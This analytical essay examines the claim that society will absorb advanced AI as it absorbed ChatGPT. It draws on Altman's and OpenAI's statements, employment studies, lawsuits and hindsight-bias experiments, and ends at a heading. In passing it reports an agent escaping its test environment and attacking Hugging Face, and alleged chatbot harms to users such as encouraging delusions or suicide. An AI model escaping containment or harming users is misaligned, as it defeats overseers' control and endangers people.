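# Predicting how society will adapt to AI from how it absorbed past advances

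## What is the argument from past absorption, and who makes it?

The argument from past absorption is that society will absorb future advances in artificial intelligence (AI) because it absorbed earlier ones without crisis. The earlier advances people usually have in mind are chat assistants, AI systems they use mainly by typing or talking. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 800 million people were using it every week by December 2025. For most of them, work, school and family life went on much as before. Some people conclude that even much larger or faster advances will be manageable too.

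The most prominent person to make the argument is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Versions of it also appear in OpenAI's policy writing and in talks by its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. In every case the argument comes with reservations, which affect how strong a claim it makes.

Absorption means that institutions and people adjust to a change while their main functions continue, even if the change does a good deal of harm. Suppose a university has to rebuild all its exams because students hand in machine-written essays. If it goes on teaching and awarding degrees, it has absorbed the change. A crisis is a breakdown of a main social function that ordinary institutions cannot repair in the time available. Whether damage amounts to a crisis therefore depends partly on speed, since a society may be able to repair in ten years what it could not repair in ten weeks.

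A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI capability advances in months by as much as it earlier did in years or decades. Altman has suggested that AI might help researchers do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month, which would be a tenfold or 120-fold speed-up. If a regulator took two years to write a rule, researchers would meanwhile do 20 years' worth of research at the old pace in the first case, and 240 years' worth in the second. This is only a rough illustration, since real research has bottlenecks that the arithmetic leaves out.

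### The argument step by step

Its proponents mostly make the argument in passing, in a blog post or halfway through a podcast, so any numbered version is a reconstruction. A fair one runs:

1. Chat assistants were a large shock.
2. Society absorbed them without crisis.
3. Coming advances in AI will resemble chat assistants in the ways that matter for absorption.
4. So society will absorb the coming advances too.

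This argument is an induction, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises were true. It also depends on chat assistants having been a large shock and on society having adjusted to them easily. But the simplest explanation for an easy adjustment is that the shock was small, in which case the adjustment is weak evidence about how society would handle a large one.

The argument also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that people adapt better than they expect to. If they do, a worried forecaster should correct for that bias by expecting better adaptation. The strong version holds that society will adapt however fast change comes. Evidence for the weak version does not establish the strong one. Someone who expects to hold their breath for thirty seconds and manages a minute has learned that they underrate themselves, but not whether they could last ten minutes.

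A forecaster needs a claim somewhere between the two, that society can adapt at whatever speed AI in fact reaches. Supporting that claim requires estimates of the coming speed and of society's adaptive capacity, meaning the largest or fastest change society can adjust to without crisis. The texts below contain quite a lot about the speed and much less about the capacity.

### *The Gentle Singularity*

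Sam Altman makes the argument most fully in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025. The singularity is an old term for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. Altman opens by saying that the takeoff has begun and that humanity is close to building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Yet he finds the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

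His main explanation is that people already live with remarkable machines and, "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it". Their expectations also rise with the technology, so people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects progress to keep accelerating and people to remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". He grants that whole classes of jobs will go away, but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. He cites the way people found new work after the Industrial Revolution as a precedent.

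Altman comes closest to a proof when he writes that technological progress is an exponential curve that always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asks readers to compare how a forecast of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. The forecast would have sounded wild, but the years were liveable, and presumably the same will be true of the next forecast.

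Altman's geometry is right. If capability doubles every year, it was one thirty-second of today's level five years ago and will be thirty-two times today's level five years from now. The gain over the next five years will then be thirty-two times the gain over the last five, so the future looks much steeper than the past, and the ratio is the same at every point on the curve. Altman can therefore fairly say that some of the dread people feel when they look ahead comes from where they are standing.

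But the same fact weakens the reassurance, because a curve that looks the same from every point also looks the same just before change exceeds what society can handle. People can't tell from a flat-looking past whether they have reached that point. Whether steady exponential change stays bearable depends largely on what people and institutions respond to. If they respond to proportional change, every doubling feels like the last and the change stays bearable indefinitely. If they respond to absolute amounts, such as the number of workers who must retrain in a given year, each doubling is harder than the one before. In a rapid takeoff, the doubling time shrinks, so even proportional change speeds up and the curve no longer looks the same from every point.

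Getting used to a change is also different from absorbing it. Altman's evidence is mostly about how things feel, and so is his forecast that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". The absorption that matters for avoiding a crisis is whether hospitals, courts, power grids and labour markets keep working. People can get used to a change that their institutions have not begun to deal with, or stay upset for years about one that their institutions handled well.

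### The Turing test and the two weeks

Altman returned to the theme in October 2025 in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. His example was the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its typed conversation can pass for a person's. For decades people treated this as the great test of AI. Then, in Altman's telling, machines passed the popular version of it, the world "freaked out for like a week, two weeks", and everyone moved on. (That is a figure of speech more than a measurement, and how long the upset really lasted is something to check against the record.)

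Later in the conversation he applied the same pattern to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines roughly as AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. He predicted that AGI will come, that it will go "whooshing by", and that the world will change less than one would think it should. One of his "retrospective observations" was that people and societies are "so much more adaptable than we think". On its own, that phrase is the weak version of the argument, a remark about forecasts that overshot, and the AGI prediction it supports goes well beyond that.

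Altman also said in the interview that society and technology have to evolve together, and that a company "can't just drop the thing at the end". By his account, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later its video generator Sora, partly to give people a taste of what was coming. If that is why people adjusted smoothly, the lesson of ChatGPT applies to advances released to the public in stages, but much less to a system that a company builds and uses internally long before anyone outside has seen it.

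He also described an "immense" overhang of unused capability. He said most of the world still thinks about what ChatGPT can do, while a smaller group of programmers works with much stronger tools, and a few scientists are further ahead again. So by late 2025, most people had got used to AI that was weaker than the best available.

OpenAI made the Turing test story something like a company position in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going" after that milestone, and summed up the result as some great new products and not much change in the world. It expects large advances over the next few years, but it also expects day-to-day life to "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live "has a lot of inertia".

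Inertia and adaptability are different explanations, and they support different forecasts. An adaptable society adjusts to a change, while a society with a lot of inertia has had little to adjust to because most people haven't taken the change up yet. Inertia provides safety where AI's effects depend on people adopting it, but much less where AI can affect people who never adopted it, as in a cyberattack. If inertia explains most of the calm, the claim that chat assistants were a large shock also looks doubtful, at least for the years in question.

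### The limits the proponents set

None of these texts defends the strong version consistently. In the interview with a16z, Altman followed the prediction about AGI with a warning that the absence of a "really scary giant risk" so far "doesn't mean it never will" appear. He expects "some really bad stuff" to happen, as it did with earlier technologies, and expects society to develop guardrails in response. He would also like very careful safety testing, but only for models that become extremely superhuman. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that society can adapt to anything. It suggests he thinks the record with chat assistants doesn't extend to such models.

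OpenAI went further and included the uncertainty in its recommendations, describing two schools of thought. One treats AI as a "normal technology" that will progress like the printing press or the internet, slowly enough for people and ordinary policy to adjust. The other holds that superintelligence will develop and spread faster than humanity has seen before. OpenAI reasoned that if society would struggle to adapt to that in the "normal way", typical regulation probably wouldn't do much either, and several governments would have to work closely with the laboratories on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI did not say which school is right. It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, and said research should inform the decision about whether to slow down the whole field.

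In either case the company wants what it calls a resilience ecosystem, modeled on the encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams that people built up as the internet spread. The comparison with cybersecurity is a good one, but the internet became safe enough to live with because people did a great deal of work on it. Unless somebody does equivalent work on AI in time, the internet's history doesn't support a forecast that society will absorb AI too.

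Altman worried about timing before he wrote the essay. According to Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he told a Stanford audience in May 2024 that he was concerned about whether society could adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes AGI would bring, and that he thought people were more likely to overlook this danger than a cataclysm. In December 2025, six months after writing that people can adapt to almost anything, he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him, Fortune reported. He said that people need time to adapt and that "you could imagine us getting that wrong".

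### How the argument changed in 2026

The two strands diverged further in February 2026, when Altman spoke in New Delhi at Express Adda, a public conversation held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reported that he said the world was not prepared. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing", and attributed the change of pace to technology OpenAI was already using internally.

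Yet NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* quotes him making the historical case to *The Indian Express* with no sign of anxiety. He said that people panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution and were "shockingly wrong", that the change will be slower than some predict, and that people will eventually find new things to do. These statements can all be true if AI capability is advancing quickly while its effect on employment lags. But in that case the optimism depends mostly on the technology spreading slowly, and rather little on people's record of adapting.

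Achiam spoke about the same problem that month, in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He expects that within a couple of years people will look back and say AI crossed the AGI threshold, though they may not be able to say when. He also drew on history, noting that industrial cities had filthy air and water, and that society gradually identified the problem, argued about it and set new standards. But he acknowledged that AI is moving faster than past advances did. The agricultural revolution took millennia, the Industrial Revolution centuries and the internet a couple of decades, while AI went from borderline gibberish in 2015 to hard research problems in 2025. He thinks society now lags the technology "somewhat significantly". He asked whether society will adapt quickly enough, and he favours new or larger social safety nets in case it doesn't.

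By August the emphasis had shifted back to adaptation. In a16z's summary of Achiam and Jaffee's conversation, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026), Achiam explains why most people have "quietly adapted" to capabilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier, and why the biggest changes may arrive gradually. The wording is the firm's, not Achiam's. The summary also lists as a topic what happens when AI finds software vulnerabilities faster than people can patch them, which is a clear example of adaptation failing to keep up.

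Altman changed his mind about the singularity, or at least about how to use the word. In October 2025 he agreed with his interviewer that the arrival of AGI would not be the singularity. In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that it would be hugely positive for the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted the remark with the previous year's picture of gradual change, and with an incident a week earlier in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

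The new usage of "singularity" makes the argument sound stronger than it is, because it suggests that the singularity has arrived, ordinary life has continued, and society has already passed the hardest test. People were originally worried about systems that outclass humans across the board and act widely in the world, and changing what the word means does not make those systems arrive any sooner.

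Some optimists about AI make a different argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins by attacking the extinction scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. As Alexander and Robbins both present it, Pinker's case is about what intelligence is. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as holding that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and limited by what observation and experiment can teach it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, picks out the same point, along with Pinker's description of numerical odds of doom as "moods with decimal points". Alexander replies that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a good argument for where the improvement will stop.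 Their dispute is about how large the coming change will be. Someone who sides with Pinker has little need of the argument from past absorption, because on his view there will be no overwhelming jump to absorb.

### Mowshowitz's reply

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Altman's essay most directly, going through it passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. His central objection is that the world becomes weird when something is built, not when people are close to building it. If the takeoff has only just started, he argues, we should expect the world to look normal, and he calls this the "calm before the storm". When people say that the singularity hasn't hit hard so far, he replies that this "doesn't bear on the question at all".

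The lack of a crisis so far is evidence only to the extent that optimists and pessimists would have given it different odds. Suppose optimists would have given a 95% chance of getting this far without a crisis, and pessimists, who expect the trouble later, 80%. Someone who began undecided between the two should then move only from 50% to about 54% in favour of the optimists. The shift would be much larger if pessimists had based their case on chat assistants themselves causing a breakdown.

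So "at all" is probably a little too strong. In his own essay, Mowshowitz wonders why there have been so few scams, deepfakes and cybercrimes, and so few giant boosts in productivity, given what the models could already do. This suggests he would have expected more. He thinks most people don't try things and don't know what is possible, and that they are "used to" AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. If he's right, society hasn't yet experienced much of what AI can already do. His surprise gives some support to the weak version of the argument but none to the strong version.

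His other objection is that people cannot adapt to some kinds of change. Some events are like decapitation, he writes, which nobody adapts to because it kills you. Nor can people adapt their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Past adjustments to machinery worked because displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do, but this would not work if AI were better at the new tasks too. He points to chess, where a human working with a computer could briefly beat a computer alone, until the human no longer added anything. He is disputing the claim that coming advances will resemble chat assistants. His objection holds only if AI that capable arrives, and arrives faster than people can arrange to live with it, which those who regard AI as a normal technology dispute.

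Several of the argument's premises therefore need checking. Records from the time are better than memory for judging how large the shock of chat assistants was and how smoothly society absorbed it, because people who know how events turned out tend to remember them as more predictable than they were. Robust institutions, deliberate preparation, slow uptake and luck could each explain a smooth adjustment, but they have different implications for future advances. Most of all, the argument depends on coming advances being similar to past ones in size, speed and kind, unless society's capacity to adapt grows along with them.

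## How smoothly were chat assistants absorbed?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the a16z interview, Altman recalled that the alarm that followed lasted a week or two. Dated records from the next year show a much longer reaction, in which several institutions banned the technology and later worked out how to accommodate it.

### The first year

Schools were among the first to react. In early January 2023 New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, citing harm to learning and doubts about the accuracy of its answers. Four and a half months later, on 18 May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced that the city was dropping the ban and conceded that it had been a knee-jerk response. Teachers then had the harder job of deciding what purpose homework should serve.

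Employers went through something similar. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. Samsung banned such tools in early May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Apple limited them later that month. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) notes that many employers at first restricted ChatGPT because they worried about confidentiality and wrong answers. In its late-2024 survey of Danish workers, about 43% of workplaces in the most affected occupations encouraged chatbots and about 6% prohibited them.

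The public argument intensified in the spring, partly because OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed it, but the leading laboratories carried on. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

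On 2 May Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike. Pay and staffing were the larger issues, but AI became one of the most visible. The strike lasted 148 days, and the contract that ended it barred studios from treating machine output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. It also required studios to tell writers when any material they gave them was machine-generated. On 16 May Altman appeared before a US Senate subcommittee and recommended that the government license the most capable models. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

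That summit opened 48 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Comparing this directly with Altman's two weeks would be unfair, because a summit isn't a panic, and Altman may have meant only the time it took most people to stop being astonished. The year's events also weren't all responses to one shock. The pause letter was about systems stronger than GPT-4, and the writers' contract was due for renegotiation anyway. A person who followed the news casually could have had several frights that year, with ordinary weeks between them, and truthfully described each as short.

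But the argument from past absorption is about how society adjusted, and adjustment took weeks or months even in the easy cases. Italy's dispute involved one regulator and one company that wanted to comply, and it still took four weeks. New York's schools took four and a half months to reverse a decision that was entirely their own. The writers won their protections by striking for nearly five months. Anyone who remembers the episode as two weeks of fuss will therefore underestimate how long the adjustment took and how much of it people had to fight for.

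People who knew the field stayed astonished for longer than two weeks. In the summer of 2023, *Language models surprised us*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, collected evidence that experts mostly hadn't seen the advance coming. In a 2021 contest, forecasters with strong records predicted that the best model in June 2022 would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50%. In a survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT arrived, AI researchers expected it to be years before a machine could write a high-school history essay. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told the Senate in July 2023 that the "giant leap" had surprised many researchers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had long expected progress to take centuries, described "a certain kind of terror of an oncoming tsunami".

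Chat assistants were a large shock to experts, in that they differed greatly from what experts expected. Whether they were also a large shock to the economy or to institutions depends on how much people's work and lives had to change. Hofstadter's terror is good evidence that experts were surprised, but almost no evidence of a large shock to the economy or to institutions.

### What happened to jobs

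Many people feared mass unemployment more than any other crisis, and economists have measured the effects on work in some detail. Their findings range from no measurable effect to a 19% shortfall, and look hard to reconcile.

Humlum and Vestergaard have unusually good data on who uses chatbots. They chose 11 occupations in which effects should appear early, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to answer a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 replied each time, and the 2024 replies covered 7,000 workplaces. Denmark keeps monthly records of every job, so the researchers could link each reply to that person's earnings and hours through December 2024.

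Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed instead of where they ended up. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they already earned more before ChatGPT. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since November 2022, the advantage disappeared. Their estimated effects on earnings and hours centre on zero and are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2% in either direction. They found the same for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change either.

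This result is informative because many workers were using the tools. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had tried one at work, and where employers provided encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 93% had. Roughly 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots in some way had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing systems, and 85% of users put at least some of the time they saved into other work. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers absorbed the technology by rearranging tasks, before any effect appeared in pay or hours.

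This is the best evidence that chat assistants were really absorbed, and it counts against the suspicion that the lack of disruption was only inertia. Even some people who didn't use chatbots had to adjust: one in ten teachers who had never used one reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to what their students did with it. Some workers gained from the adjustment. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, though there were too few of them to shift the average.

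The result may not hold for heavier use or for more capable tools. Use was often light, and even with every kind of employer support, only 28% of workers used a chatbot daily. The records also end in December 2024, when the typical tool still answered questions and drafted text, and agents that complete long tasks by themselves were not yet common.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes how the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for broader effects in American data from the first 33 months after ChatGPT. The lab tracked the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each kind of job. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the jobs it can do best should shrink, and more of the unemployed should come from those jobs. The lab found neither change. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival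 of computers and of the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the main cause. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

The Yale researchers acknowledge in the Brookings article that their method would clearly detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

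### The young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and track employment in each fifth separately for each age group.

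Like Yale's analysis, the sample shows no widespread displacement across the workforce as a whole. Total employment in it rose about 6% after November 2022, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the most exposed occupations as in the rest, they would now employ 110 workers of that age for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer, and this is the headline figure. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

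Very little of this happened through dismissals. Young people in exposed jobs were leaving or losing them less often than before, but firms were hiring fewer newcomers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. In those where they mostly use it to help with a task, employment held steady or grew. By the same measure the gap stood at 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in under a year. (The first version of the paper gave 13% for that month, but it used a different calculation, and anyone who sets 13 against 19 will exaggerate the growth.)

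Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated how much of this AI caused, and they give three good reasons for caution. The first is education. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to about 9. The data don't show whether something else went wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or whether AI hurt them more because formal schooling teaches the kind of written-down knowledge that language models handle best.

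The decline in exposed occupations for young workers after ChatGPT's release seems to be more than the unwinding of an earlier boom. These occupations boomed in 2020 and then slid back, but by November 2022 they had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations. If the boom had only been unwinding, the slide should have stopped there. Instead, they fell about 17 points further, including during a period when interest rates were coming down.

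The sample is the most awkward of the three. Firms that use ADP are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The economists' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Even with that explanation, the 19% figure covers only one large group of firms, and the national figure could be quite a bit lower.

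Other researchers have found signs of the same thing. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) mentions other American and British studies in which hiring of young workers in exposed jobs weakened from 2022, though that is rather early for ChatGPT to be the whole cause. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors.

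Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, seem to find the opposite. They examined unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that this might be the first summer in which workplaces used enough AI for the effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not officially looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

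### How the studies fit together

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies count different workers. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of employees, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in that group's employment amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. A loss of that size would barely change the occupational mix that Yale tracks, particularly since employers kept adding older workers in many of the same occupations. The Yale researchers and Brynjolfsson and colleagues can therefore both be right, since employment can fall among young workers in exposed occupations without broad disruption to the labor market.

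The studies of graduates differ mainly in what they count as a bad outcome. An accounting graduate who can't find an accounting job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu, who measure unemployment, don't count the loss. The graduate still earns less, which the Census working paper does measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues may see almost no effect on base pay because they look at pay in exposed jobs, which leaves out the graduate in the shop. Fairlie and Wu may also have missed a moderate rise in unemployment, because they rely on a monthly government survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found very noisy for small groups of workers.

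The Danish results are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is taking junior jobs, because one would then expect the firms that use it most to cut those jobs fastest. Denmark also saw early-career employment fall in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. But Humlum and Vestergaard could check which employers encouraged chatbot use, and young workers did no worse at those firms than elsewhere. The share of early-career workers in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms encouraging chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of that fall, or less than a quarter.

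One possible explanation is that employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it yet. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss this, because both groups would be holding back. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possibility, along with ordinary economic conditions. The Danish data may also end too early to show the effect, although the ADP gap was already 13 points in 2024. The American Community Survey showed very little effect in the same years, which suggests that the effect up to 2024 was small in most places and that the ADP firms were unusual, or perhaps early.

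AI has probably made it harder for young people to start a career in some exposed occupations, though how much harder is still unclear. It is fairly certain that AI had not reduced overall employment by the middle of 2026. This second finding matters more for the argument that society will absorb AI as it absorbed past advances, but it supports that argument less than its proponents might like. The Danish evidence of reorganised work suggests that the economy did adapt somewhat, but the light daily use suggests that the shock was also fairly small.

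### Harm to users

Chat assistants may also harm the people who confide in them, which payroll records don't measure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other suits. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

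Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented or imitated personalities, had been sued over the deaths of users who were minors. The company, which investors once valued at more than a billion dollars, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general then objected to any sale of users' chats. In early December the company said a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. It also said the service would keep running without the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

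These are allegations, and a bankruptcy doesn't prove them. Hundreds of millions of people use chat assistants every week, so some users will die by suicide or become delusional whatever the software does, and a court has to decide whether the software made the difference in a particular case. Still, at that scale even a very low rate of real harm would affect many people, and employment statistics wouldn't show it.

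The lawsuits can also serve as evidence that society is coping, since courts and attorneys general are doing their ordinary work. But they mostly act after the injury. If the allegations are true, society adjusted by people being hurt first and the law responding some years later. Societies often absorb new products this way, but it is a poor process to rely on if the injuries could be much larger or irreversible.

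### Public feeling

A great many people now use chat assistants, which partly supports Altman's claim that everyone soon moved on from the Turing test. But nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was too slow (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

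The poll does not refute the claim that society adjusted, because people who worry about the pace of AI may still be comfortable with the AI they have. But it is some evidence against the idea that people stopped minding. They may have grown used to each product while becoming more uneasy about where AI is heading.

### Continuity for whom?

There is strong evidence that chat assistants have not caused a crisis, if a crisis means a breakdown that ordinary institutions cannot repair in time. Schools kept teaching, film studios went back to work, total employment grew, and the 2024 elections went ahead despite fears of deepfakes. When something did go wrong, a chancellor, regulator, union or court had months or years to respond.

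The claim that society absorbed chat assistants without crisis is much weaker if "without crisis" means that no group suffered a serious and lasting loss. Young people trying to enter exposed occupations have probably suffered one, although how much AI contributed is uncertain. If the plaintiffs are right, some families have suffered far worse. If "without crisis" means that the public calmed down, the claim is false in the United States.

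What people can conclude depends on which definition they have in mind. Someone who defends the premise by pointing to total employment has shown that the system as a whole kept going, so the most they can forecast is that it will keep going next time. "Manageable" usually sounds like a promise to individuals, but this forecast can't reassure a 22-year-old or a parent, because the losses they worry about also occurred while the system kept going.

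The two are also linked over time, because today's juniors would normally become senior staff. According to EconoTimes, Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but runs short of experienced people perhaps ten years later, unless AI can do that work too by then. Payroll data that end in June 2026 would show the savings but would be too early to show the shortage.

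## How does memory make past upheavals look smoother?

The week or two of alarm that Altman described is much shorter than the reaction in the dated records, but one loose remark in an interview is weak evidence about anyone's memory. Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out misjudge how uncertain it looked beforehand, and some surveys suggest that people also misremember what living through it was like. Both errors could make society's past adaptation seem like better evidence about AI than it is.

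Hindsight bias is an error about uncertainty, in which people who know an outcome tend to see it as more predictable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand. People can also misjudge what a past upheaval was like to live through. One form of this error is smoothed memory, in which they remember the upheaval as shorter, milder or more orderly than records from the time show. The evidence for hindsight bias is older and much stronger.

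### Telling people the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the classic experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read 150 words about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought in their own mountains, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

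Fischhoff divided them at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four each read an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of those four groups got a false ending. In one run of the experiment, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were:

| Outcome | Students given no ending | Students given this ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
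| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

All the students read the same passage, but each ending seemed more likely to those who believed it had happened. (The British actually won.) Fischhoff ran the exercise six times using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. Believing an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

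The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Presumably the officers' caution helped explain a British victory but seemed irrelevant to a British defeat.

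Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, since the outcome may be evidence of how strong the two sides were. Fischhoff therefore told other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, so trying to ignore it helped very little.

It is likewise reasonable to judge society more resilient after seeing how 2023 went, but it is a mistake to assume the outcome looked about as safe in December 2022 as it does now.

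### Misremembered forecasts

People make a similar mistake about their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the probability of 15 possible events per trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to recall those probabilities, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

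For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% among students asked to recall their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% among those asked after three to six months. As a result, the students remembered being surprised less often than they had been. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had.

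The evidence is much weaker for crises that didn't occur. When students believed that an event had not happened, only 57% of them mostly recalled probabilities that were too low, which could easily be chance. Over the longer gap, the figure was 51%. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention to events that don't happen. They also pointed out that Nixon's trips produced fewer results than many observers had expected, so the students may have remembered being surprised that some events didn't happen.

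Something similar may be true of AI. OpenAI's remark about how little daily life changed after the Turing test sounds more like a memory of surprise than a claim to have known all along. Hindsight bias may be stronger in people who think of the outcome as something that happened, such as schools and employers adjusting, than in people who think of it as a disaster that didn't happen.

### How strong is hindsight bias?

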